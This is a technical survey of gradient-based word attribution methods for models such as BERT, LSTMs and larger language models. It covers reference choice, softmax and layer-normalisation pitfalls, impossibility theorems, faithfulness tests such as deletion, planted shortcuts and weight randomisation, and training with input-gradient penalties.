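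They then tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One copy received pixel values between 0 and 1, and the other received values between −1 and 0, with its bias adjusted to compensate. The plain gradients were identical, but gradient-times-input and integrated gradients with a zero reference produced different heatmaps for the two copies. Integrated gradients with a black reference image produced the same heatmaps for both, because black was defined as the smallest pixel value in the data and so shifted with the inputs. But when they shifted the inputs by a checkered pattern instead of a constant brightness, the pattern appeared in the heatmaps for the black reference too.

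A shift is even simpler to hide in a text model. BERT adds a position embedding to each word embedding before doing anything else. Adding a vector $m$ to every word embedding and subtracting it from every position embedding leaves every sum, and so every prediction, unchanged. The gradient $g_i$ also stays the same, but the word's gradient-times-input changes by $g_i \cdot m$, which differs from token to token and can change their ranking. The training loss depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so it doesn't determine how a shared vector is divided between the two tables.

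The usual fix is to choose the reference deliberately. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that carries no signal and gives a model output near zero. A near-zero output isn't enough, because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", and the alterations would then show up in the heatmap. For text they use the zero embedding. They admit that it isn't a valid input, but defend it by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Another option is the embedding of the mask token, which replaced hidden words in BERT's training. It would at least shift with the other embeddings if the whole table were shifted, but it marks a missing word, which isn't the same as carrying no information. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* lists how to choose a good reference from data as an open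 question.

### What the softmax ignores

As the example of "film" showed, a change shared by every logit can alter the logit gradients but not the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that logit gradients are arbitrary. For any function $q$ of the input, let

$$\tilde{S}_k(x) = S_k(x) + q(x) \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \nabla \tilde{S}_k = \nabla S_k + \nabla q$$

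for every class $k$. The new model makes the same predictions with the same loss, but its logit gradients can be anything at all.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carries this out on the image network VGG19. Heatmaps from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture for every class, while heatmaps from its probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) warns that two ordinary training runs could also produce models that differ in this way. Training does little to cause this difference, because the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. But it also doesn't force the common part of the logits to be zero.

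Logit gradients can be arbitrary, yet they often look sensible. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of its data. One can read the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised probability density over the inputs of that class. On this reading, the logit gradient points towards inputs that are more typical of the class, and it looks sensible when the implicit density resembles the real one. They tested the idea on small photographs by adding a training term that improves the resemblance. The gradients became more structured, and they became less structured when the resemblance was reduced. With the extra term, accuracy on 100 classes fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. If they are right, a logit gradient partly shows what the inputs of a class look like, rather than what separates them from other classes.

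The obvious repair is to differentiate the log-probability or the loss, where the common function cancels. But this brings saturation back. With two classes,

$$\nabla \log P_1 = (1 - P_1)(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2)$$

and the factor in front is 0.007 when the logits differ by 5. The difference of the two logits avoids both problems, since $q$ cancels and no factor shrinks the gradient. With more classes, the log-odds do the same job:

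$$\log \frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = S_c - \log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp(S_k)$$

This output is still exposed to saturation in the layers below.

### A score that layer normalisation sets to zero

The plain sum of the gradient vanishes in BERT because layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector. The same layer also divides by the vector's spread, and this can make gradient-times-input vanish as well. For a token vector $x$ whose $d$ numbers have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the layer computes

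$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (A learned scaling and shift follow, which don't affect the argument.) If $\epsilon$ is zero, doubling $x$ doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so $\mathrm{LN}(cx) = \mathrm{LN}(x)$ for every positive $c$. If the rest of the network receives token $i$ only through this layer, the output doesn't depend on $c$ at all, and therefore

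$$0 = \frac{d}{dc} S(x_1, \dots, c\,x_i, \dots, x_n)\Big|_{c=1} = g_i \cdot x_i$$

If rescaling a token's embedding doesn't change the output, the sum of gradient times input over that embedding is zero by Euler's theorem, however much the token matters. For example, suppose the embedding is $x = (3, 1, -1)$ and the output is its first component after layer normalisation, 1.22. The gradient is (0.102, −0.204, 0.102), and the products 0.306, −0.204 and −0.102 add up to zero. Unsigned scores avoid this problem, since the L2 norm is 0.25 for the gradient and 0.38 for the elementwise product.

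The result is exact under four conditions. The vector in the dot product must be the whole vector that enters the layer, no other connection may carry it around the layer, its numbers must not all be equal, and $\epsilon$ must be zero. With a positive $\epsilon$, the score is

$$g_i \cdot x_i = \frac{\epsilon}{v + \epsilon}\; h_i \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the gradient with respect to the normalised vector. For a variance of 0.01, the fraction is $10^{-10}$ with BERT's $\epsilon$ of $10^{-12}$, and 0.001 with the $10^{-5}$ of its successor RoBERTa.

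*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the same factor and describes a "relevance collapse". The paper defines the mean and variance across the tokens of a text, so only the total of the scores would have to be zero. Language models instead normalise each token's vector separately, so the algebra applies to each token.

BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT all normalise immediately, but only after adding position information to the word embedding. Write $e_i$ for the word embedding and $u_i$ for everything added to it. The theorem then applies to the sum, $g_i \cdot (e_i + u_i) = 0$, and so

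$$g_i \cdot e_i = -\,g_i \cdot u_i$$

The dot product with the word embedding alone needn't be zero, but it is always the negative of the score for the word's position, so it is hard to accept as the word's contribution. BLOOM, a multilingual language model, normalises its word embeddings with nothing added, so the word's own score is zero. In GPT-2 and the Llama models, the embedding also bypasses the first normalisation through a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, so the theorem doesn't apply to their embeddings. It does apply to the vector that enters the last normalisation before the logits, because nothing bypasses that normalisation.

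Integrated gradients with a zero reference has the same problem. If the path starts at zero for BERT's summed vectors, every point after that is a rescaled copy of the real input, and the network gives almost all of these copies the same output as the real input. The output jumps near the very start, about one hundred-thousandth of the way along for the values above, while the first of 100 steps is at one hundredth. The computed scores are therefore all close to zero, even with 1,000 steps. The check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend would reveal the failure, because the scores wouldn't add up to the change in output. Keeping the position embeddings in place and varying only the word embeddings avoids the problem.

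Ali and colleagues fix gradient-times-input by treating the divisor $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$ as a constant in the backward pass. Layer normalisation then acts as a linear step, and the score passes through it intact. They also hold constant the weights in attention, which a transformer uses to mix token vectors. Those weights are computed from the same vectors they multiply, so attention resembles the function $x^2$, for which gradient-times-input gave 18 instead of 9. With both changes, the scores came much closer to adding up to the output, and they ranked inputs better than plain gradient-times-input on all nine datasets tested. The computation was also slightly faster. But the gradient is no longer that of the model that made the prediction. A word such as "not" may matter mainly because it redirects attention to other words, and holding the attention weights constant leaves that effect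 out of the word's score.

### Noise and the distance between words

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps whenever the input crosses from one piece to the next. A deep network can have many small pieces, and the slope at a single point may say little about the trend around it. A smooth function shows the effect just as well:

$$f(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(1000x) \qquad\qquad f'(x) = 1 + \cos(1000x)$$

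The function stays within 0.001 of a straight line of slope 1, but its derivative varies between 0 and 2. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that two models can have similar loss values but very different loss gradients. Differentiating the loss therefore solves the softmax problem but not this one.

SmoothGrad suits this case well. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spans several ripples, and the average of 30 gradients is typically within about 0.13 of the true trend. But SmoothGrad can't fix a flaw in the score it averages. When Kindermans and colleagues applied it to gradient-times-input, the heatmaps still changed when the inputs were shifted. It also doesn't help with saturation unless the noise is large enough to leave the flat region.

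For text, the noise would need to reach very far. If two embeddings both have length $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance between them is

$$\|e - e'\|_2 = r\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

The embeddings of unrelated words are nearly at right angles, so they lie about $1.41r$ apart. Even two words with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are $r$ apart, as far as either is from the zero vector. Replacing a word is therefore often a larger step than setting its embedding to zero. If the first-order estimate of the log-odds is off by 0.0005 after 1% of the step and the curvature stays the same, it is off by 5 at the new word, enough to change a probability of 0.5 to 0.993.

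Random noise is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a word. In 768 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.036 per number has a typical length of 1, but its direction is random and almost at right angles to the line towards any particular word. Increasing the noise mostly moves the input to points where there is no word. The reliable alternative is to replace the word and run the model again. Blanking the word out is less reliable because, as Sundararajan and colleagues note about altered images, the output may change only because the input is unlike those the network was trained on.

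### What an impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness, which makes the scores add up, does not protect against these errors when the question is how the model behaves near the input. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

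The argument needs only one feature. With a reference of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Consider three models:

- Model A is $f(x) = x$. It rises through the input, and its score is 1.
- Model B climbs from 0 to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls with a slope of −1, so that $f(1) = 1$. Its score is also 1, although increasing the feature now lowers the output.
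- Model C starts at 1, falls to 0.8 at $x = 0.8$ and then follows model A. Near the input it is identical to A, but its score is 0.

The score depends on what the model does at a distant reference, so opposite behaviours can produce the same score, and the same behaviour can produce different scores.

The general theorem rests on two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with the reference at least partly outside the range of interest. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition if the chosen behaviour is itself piecewise linear. Suppose someone uses the score to decide which of two behaviours a model shows, such as rising or falling. Under these assumptions, the worst-case probabilities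 of a correct answer under the two behaviours add up to at most 1 for any decision rule, which a coin flip also achieves.

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. Gradient-times-input isn't complete either, as the 0.033 in the sigmoid example shows. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature, while complete and linear methods can't. How small the changes must be depends on the model, since a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it.

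The theorem is less conclusive for word replacements. When the reference is the zero vector, the range of interest can't include changes that move any of the embedding's numbers to zero or past it. Most replacements fall outside that range because they flip the sign of some of those numbers. The theorem is also about the worst case, and a network trained in the ordinary way might behave better than models B and C.

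Two further results suggest that this hope is limited. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, a complete and linear score with a suitable reference has the opposite sign to the true slope at $x = 1$ more than a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. They tested whether they could use the scores to tell which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular data, but no method did on images.

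Later impossibility results concern correlated features, which are very common in language. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that one group of correlated features is enough to make individual scores fail even for very simple functions, and scores groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models can rely on correlated features in different orders, no ranking of those features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if "church" and "service" nearly always appear together, one classifier may rely more on "church" and an equally accurate one more on "service", so no single ranking of the two words can be faithful to both classifiers.

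Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether any of ten features can change the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. That guarantee requires a known limit on how steep the model can be. Testing words doesn't require this limit because the possible replacements are finite. Trying 50 replacements for each word of a 200-word review takes 10,000 forward passes, although this tests only one replacement at a time.

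## Experiments on whether the scores are faithful

Researchers cannot directly observe which words a network used, so experiments on faithfulness need a substitute for the correct answer. Researchers have tried deleting words, planting a shortcut, randomising the network's weights and relying on the rules of grammar. The same scoring method can rank first in one of these tests and near last in another.

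### Deleting the words with the highest scores

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If a score has found the words that matter, removing them should lower that probability a lot, while keeping only those words should hardly lower it. The ERASER benchmark turned these two expectations into measures. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted class, $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$ its probability and $r$ the set of tokens with the highest scores. Then

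$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus r)_{\hat{y}} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(r)_{\hat{y}}$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens. A high comprehensiveness is good, and so is a low sufficiency. If the probability falls to 0.60 without the top words and to 0.90 with nothing else, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency 0.05. Sufficiency can even be negative, because a model is sometimes more confident about a few words than about the whole text. Both measures depend on how many tokens count as the top ones, so Zaman and Belinkov, following the benchmark's approach, average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

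Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, masked the tokens in order of decreasing score, 10% at a time, until none were left. At each step they measured how well the model still classified the test set. The area under the resulting curve is small if performance collapses early, so a lower number is better. They tested BERT, a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. They trained each network five times. These are the average results for BERT:

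| Score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Dot product, divided by $d$ | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| L2 norm of the elementwise product | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |

Both norms did much better than random numbers on the sentence pairs and the tweets, but neither did on the film reviews, which had only 199 test documents and where the norms' results varied by about 9 points between training runs. The dot product was no better than random on the sentence pairs and the film reviews, and barely better on the tweets. It did better on the sentence pairs with the other two networks, but the gradient norm beat it in all nine combinations of network and task.

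Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging over so many dimensions smooths out the differences between words. Positive and negative products can cancel when they are summed, but dividing by $d$ has no such effect because it leaves the ranking unchanged. In BERT, layer normalisation can also push the dot product towards zero.

Integrated gradients performed badly in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021). On a dataset of sentence pairs, removing each method's top words lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 34.0 percentage points for integrated gradients and 82.2 for LIME. Keeping only the top words lowered it by 43.8 points for integrated gradients and 20.0 for LIME.

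A random search did better still, with a comprehensiveness of 87.4 and a sufficiency of −1.5. It draws sets of words at random, measures each set and keeps the best, so it optimises the quantity that the test reports. Its better result is therefore weak evidence against integrated gradients. LIME's better result is stronger evidence, although LIME also has an advantage because it fits its scores to the model's predictions on texts with words removed.

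Hase and colleagues report that plain gradients did much worse than the other methods. However, they reduced each gradient to the sum of its components, which layer normalisation makes uninformative in BERT, so their result is little evidence about the gradient norm.

### Deleted text is unlike real text

A review with half its words masked is unlike anything an ordinary classifier sees in training. The probability may fall because the model has lost information, or because its output is unpredictable on unusual inputs. Hooker and others raised this objection for image models, and Bastings and Filippova raised it for text.

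Hase and colleagues think the objection needs a different argument. For a single trained model, they say, changing the words clearly caused the drop. Their concern is that the model's prediction on text unlike its training data depends on accidents of training. They imagine a BERT model that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves only the mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The model's output for that token therefore depends largely on the initial weights and the training settings, yet the explanation of every word relies on it. People who read an importance score expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

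How words are removed also affects the results. When they removed the same randomly chosen tokens from short film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower if the tokens were replaced with zero vectors than if they were replaced with the mask token. They recommend using either the mask token or an attention mask, which stops the network from attending to the removed positions.

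Their remedy is to train the model on damaged text. For every text in a batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the ways of removing words almost disappeared.

It also changed the test results. On the sentence pairs, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose from 34.0 to 43.2, while LIME's fell from 82.2 to 75.3. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Unfamiliar text had evidently made it easier to find words whose removal would change the prediction. Integrated gradients still scored well below LIME, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain the whole gap.

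Retraining produces a different model, so it can't show whether the scores were faithful to a classifier already in use. It also teaches the model to predict the full text's label from fragments that may contain no evidence for that label.

Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of translations avoids the problem, since both texts are ordinary sentences. Integrated gradients reached a correlation of 0.188 when averaged over the embedding dimensions and 0.610 with an L2 norm, which removes the sign. The unsigned version had also done better for gradient and input. The test measures whether scores are stable across translations, so scores that do well on it can still be wrong.

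### Planting a shortcut

A cleaner solution is to build a dataset in which the researcher knows what the model must use. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, took three real datasets: short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each by 20% with altered copies of its texts. Each copy contained new tokens, written #0 and #1, which determined its label whatever the rest of the text said. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

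- Single token: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the last two, they also put single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so a model couldn't succeed by reacting to one token alone.

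They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, which is chance. No other words in those texts could have helped the models choose the right answer. On ordinary test texts, the models trained with shortcuts lost at most 0.6 points on average, so they had still learned the original task.

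The measure is precision, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where $k$ is 1 for the single token and 2 for the others. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the results are:

| Score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Plain mean of the gradient | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient-times-input (dot product) | 0.44 | 0.82 |
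| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word token | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

(The gradients here are of the logit. The padding token fills up short texts to a common length.)

On BERT, the gradient norm found nearly every planted token with a single backward pass. Its lowest precision was 0.87, on long reviews with the token-in-context shortcut. The L1 and L2 norms worked equally well, but taking the mean of the same gradient cut precision by more than half. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and others, who used the mean, had earlier found single planted tokens in only 12% to 13% of cases.

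On the LSTM, integrated gradients with a zero reference ranked first and the gradient norm sixth. The norm usually found one token of a two-token shortcut and missed the other. For the token-in-context shortcut on toxic comments, finding both tokens meant going 26 places down the ranking on average. The dot product did much better. It also beat the norm on recurrent networks in Sushil and colleagues' experiments with rule-labelled hospital documents. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy.

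For BERT, integrated gradients with a zero reference matched the dot product in all nine combinations, with both 100 and 1,000 steps. One would expect this if the gradients were taken with respect to the vectors that enter BERT's first layer normalisation, because the gradient would then keep the same direction along the whole path and averaging couldn't change the ranking. A mask reference improved the results, but they were still worse than those of the gradient norm.

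These differences appear in one sentence from a film review, where the word "eastwood" had the highest gradient norm of all the words, the lowest dot product and a middling integrated gradient. A developer who suspected that the model was reacting to famous names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the score they used.

Each figure comes from a single training run on a two-class task in English. The planted tokens fully determine the label and never occur in ordinary text, while the evidence in a real review is often weak and spread over many words. A score can therefore be excellent at finding planted tokens but poor at ranking the words in a real review. The test also doesn't check whether a score shows which label a token supports, and the gradient norm can't show this.

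### Randomising the weights

If a score describes a network, it should change when the network does. Adebayo and others built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced the trained weights of an image network with random ones, in all layers, progressively through the network, or in one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and its relative Guided Grad-CAM had done well on other measures, but according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and others observed that neither method depended on the weights or the training data.

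The paper illustrates the idea with a linear function, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the scores. Gradient-times-input gives the scores $w_1 x_1$ and $w_2 x_2$, which also depend on the input, and the input stays the same when the weights change. If $x = (10, 0.1)$ and both weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the first feature has the larger absolute score 99% of the time. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same scores as gradient-times-input for a linear function. Both methods can therefore look insensitive to the weights just because one input is much larger than another.

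Atanasova and colleagues provide a rough version of the test for text. They measured how well each score's ranking agreed with the words people had highlighted, for trained networks and for untrained ones with random weights. On sentence pairs, the gradient norm's agreement was 0.615 for trained BERT and 0.255 for untrained BERT. Random scores gave 0.297, so BERT's agreement came from training. For the LSTM, the figures were 0.502 and 0.410. The untrained LSTM couldn't do the task but still agreed with people much better than chance, perhaps because its gradients depend on a word's position.

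On film reviews, the agreement between the LSTM's importance scores and people's highlights was 0.108 when the network was trained and 0.106 when it was untrained, though the trained network was also poor at the task. This comparison is indirect, because two very different rankings can agree equally well with the same highlights. Still, it shows that agreement with people may be almost no evidence of what a network has learned.

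*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of this test depends on the data. If an image contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce heatmaps that outline it. The researchers therefore built tasks with several objects in an image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that decided the label, and both gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. Guided backpropagation thus passed the test on these tasks, so the results gave no reason to prefer plain gradients.

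Passing the test is only weak evidence that importance scores are faithful, because random scores generated using the network's weights as the seed would also pass.

### Nouns that agree with a verb

Language models predict words instead of labels, and grammar sometimes determines which word is right. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn tested whether nouns that support a model's choice of verb or pronoun scored higher than nouns that conflict with it. When the model chose the wrong form, the nouns that matched the mistake had to score higher, so scores could pass the test by correctly explaining an error.

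Integrated gradients passed more often than plain gradient-times-input in all 12 combinations of network and dataset. On newspaper sentences with an LSTM, it passed 82% of the time, compared with 45% for gradient-times-input and 68% for the gradient norm. With a transformer, it passed 73% of the time, again more often than the other two. Random scores would have passed slightly more than half the time. Ding and Koehn consider the norm a poor fit for the test because it has no sign.

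The test assumes that the model uses the same nouns a grammarian would. In one sentence, the text before the verb was about "the fact that this happened two years ago". A transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three gradient methods gave the highest score to "recovery", a later noun that was not the subject. Either the methods were wrong, or the model got the right answer from the wrong noun. The test can't distinguish these cases, because "recovery" is also singular and both would pass. Ding and Koehn therefore treat it as a test of plausibility.

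Two tests of faithfulness measured whether scores stay the same when the model's reasoning should. One replaced nouns with others of the same gender, so that "The nun bought the son a gift because" became "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The other compared the model's scores with those from a smaller model trained to imitate its outputs. The results often differed from those of the grammar test. For sentences with one man and one woman, SmoothGrad on the LSTM passed the grammar test 98% of the time, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.14 with those from the smaller model. On a transformer with the same sentences, it passed 99% of the time, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.66.

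Even the low correlation doesn't prove that the scores are unfaithful, because the smaller LSTM may have imitated the network's outputs while relying on different words.

### Why the rankings disagree

Part of the disagreement arises only because the same name refers to different formulas in different papers. The rest arises because each test measures a different property of the model, which can change the ranking even when the scores contain no error.

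Take the tokens A, B and C from the example of the six formulas, and suppose the model is linear, with their gradients as its weights. If a deletion test replaces an embedding with the zero vector, the output falls by exactly $w_i \cdot x_i$, which is 1.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 2.5 for C. Gradient-times-input gets this order perfectly right. Now let the test insert a mask token with the embedding $m = (-1, 0)$ instead. The output then falls by

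$$w_i \cdot (x_i - m)$$

which is 2.0 for A, 2.5 for B and 1.5 for C. The order has changed from C, A, B to B, A, C, and gradient-times-input ranks the tokens exactly backwards. Integrated gradients with the mask token as its reference would be perfect here, and it would fail the first test. A deletion test thus favours the score whose hidden reference resembles the test's own way of removing words.

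The sign of a word's effect also matters. Comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted class's probability falls when words are deleted, so deleting a word that counts against that class raises the probability and lowers the score. The gradient norm may still rank such a word near the top because the model is sensitive to it. A planted shortcut avoids this conflict because only the planted tokens determine the label.

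Experiments on LSTMs give conflicting results on whether the gradient norm or the dot product is more faithful, and the reason is unclear. The gradient norm did better on all three of Atanasova and colleagues' deletion tasks. In tests with planted shortcuts, the dot product did better in seven of nine combinations and tied in another. The rankings may differ because a shortcut concentrates all the evidence in one or two tokens, but the datasets and training also differed. Neither ranking can be assumed to hold for LSTMs in general.

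For BERT, the evidence is more consistent. The gradient norm did well in the deletion tests on short texts and in nearly every planted-shortcut test, although the two kinds of test have different weaknesses. The dot product did badly in both. These results support using the norm to find the words a BERT classifier is most sensitive to, but they don't show that it measures how much each word contributed.

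### Larger language models

The BERT rankings may not carry over to newer models, which differ in both size and architecture. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, and the largest language model that Ding and Koehn tested had 247 million. Llama 3.1 8B, which is fairly small by present standards, is about 32 times larger than that. The word embeddings of Llama models also bypass the first layer normalisation, so one reason for the dot product's failure on BERT doesn't apply to them. Size alone is not a reliable guide, because Ding and Koehn found no clear pattern in the quality of the scores when they varied the depth and width of their transformers.

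Evaluations on larger models often concern internal components. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, score attention heads, neurons and the connections between parts of a network, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They run the model on two related texts that require different next tokens. For a component with activation $h(b)$ on the first text and $h(s)$ on the second, gradient-times-input becomes

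$$(h(b) - h(s))\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}$$

where $\ell$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers and the derivative is taken on the first text. The activation on the second text serves as the reference, so the formula no longer needs a zero vector. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the path between the two texts. To test a ranking, the researchers leave the top components alone, replace the activations of all the others with those from the second text, and measure how much of the original preference survives.

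Their own method learns the ranking by training a mask over the components to preserve the original answer. It significantly outperformed both gradient formulas on a public benchmark and scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, where the runner-up scored 1.95. They prove that a single step of this training would, on average, give a version of integrated gradients. The remaining steps improve the ranking on the same task used to evaluate it, much as Hase and colleagues' random search did for deleted words.

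The benchmark's measure also has flaws. Arora and colleagues note that a random ranking scores about 0.25 points because the model works again once most components are restored. They add a second measure that gives more weight to small sets of components.

These results don't show which formula works best for words. A neuron with a high score at the position of "service" may not be responding to that word, because by the later layers the vector at each position also contains information from other words. The experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues masked words to make answers more truthful is more relevant, but it didn't establish which formula best finds such words.

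Ding and Koehn recommend repeating the evaluation on the exact model being explained. This is fairly easy for a classifier that has not yet been trained, because the researcher can plant a shortcut for it to learn. Planting a shortcut in a finished language model requires further training, so the scores would describe the altered model rather than the original.

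## How an input gradient becomes part of the training loss

A score computed on a finished model leaves the model as it was. To change the model, researchers add a term that depends on the input gradients to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[\, \ell_n(\theta) + \lambda\, \Omega\big(g_n(\theta)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's parameters, $\ell_n$ is the task loss on text $n$, $g_n$ contains the input gradients of its tokens, and $\Omega$ turns them into one number. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The usual $\Omega$ is a sum of squares, but *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) also considers absolute values, which favour sparse gradients, and second derivatives.

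### One training step

A training step with a gradient penalty has four stages:

1. The forward pass computes the output and the task loss from the embeddings.
2. A backward pass runs from the chosen output down to the embeddings and gives the input gradients. The software records this computation too.
3. The penalty is computed from those gradients, multiplied by $\lambda$ and added to the task loss.
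4. A second backward pass runs from the total to the parameters. It goes back through stage 2 and then through stage 1.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the first two stages as the forward pass of a network twice as deep, so that stage 4 is ordinary backpropagation through that deeper network. Stage 4 depends on how each input gradient changes with each parameter. For BERT-base and a text of 200 tokens, a table of these mixed second derivatives would have about 17 trillion entries. The software computes only the table's product with a single vector, so it never builds the table itself. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) implements the whole step in just a few lines of code.

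The smallest example is a network with one ReLU unit, $S = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$, with $a = 3$, $w = 2$, $b = 0$ and $x = 1$. The unit is on, so the input gradient is $aw = 6$ and the squared penalty is 36. Its derivatives with respect to the parameters are

$$\frac{\partial (aw)^2}{\partial w} = 2a^2 w = 36 \qquad \frac{\partial (aw)^2}{\partial a} = 2aw^2 = 24 \qquad \frac{\partial (aw)^2}{\partial b} = 0$$

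With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty lowers $w$ to 1.964 and $a$ to 2.976, and the input gradient falls to 5.84.

### Why the penalty works in ReLU networks

The input gradient $aw$ in this example depends on $w$ and $a$, so training can change it by changing them. This works even though the second derivative of $S$ with respect to $x$ is zero except at the kink where the unit switches on, because training does not change $x$.

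The same holds for deep ReLU networks. If $W_k$ is the weight matrix of layer $k$, and $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the slope of the output along a direction $v$ is

$$\nabla S \cdot v = w^\top D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1\, v$$

A small change in the input leaves every $D_k$ unchanged, so the slope stays constant, but a small change in the weights alters it. The biases affect the slope only by changing which units are on, so a penalty on the slope has zero gradient with respect to them, as Fel and colleagues point out.

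The penalty jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. In the small example, it drops from 36 to 0 as soon as $wx + b$ becomes negative, but the derivative with respect to $b$ does not reflect this drop. Etmann argues that the jumps matter little in practice because averaging over a batch smooths them, and demonstrates this on a tiny network that learns a sine curve. Later evidence from images suggests that they may matter more. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function raised accuracy under attack by roughly 23% for models trained with a gradient penalty, but by only 1% for models trained on attacked images. BERT already uses a smooth activation function, so the jumps should be less of a problem for it.

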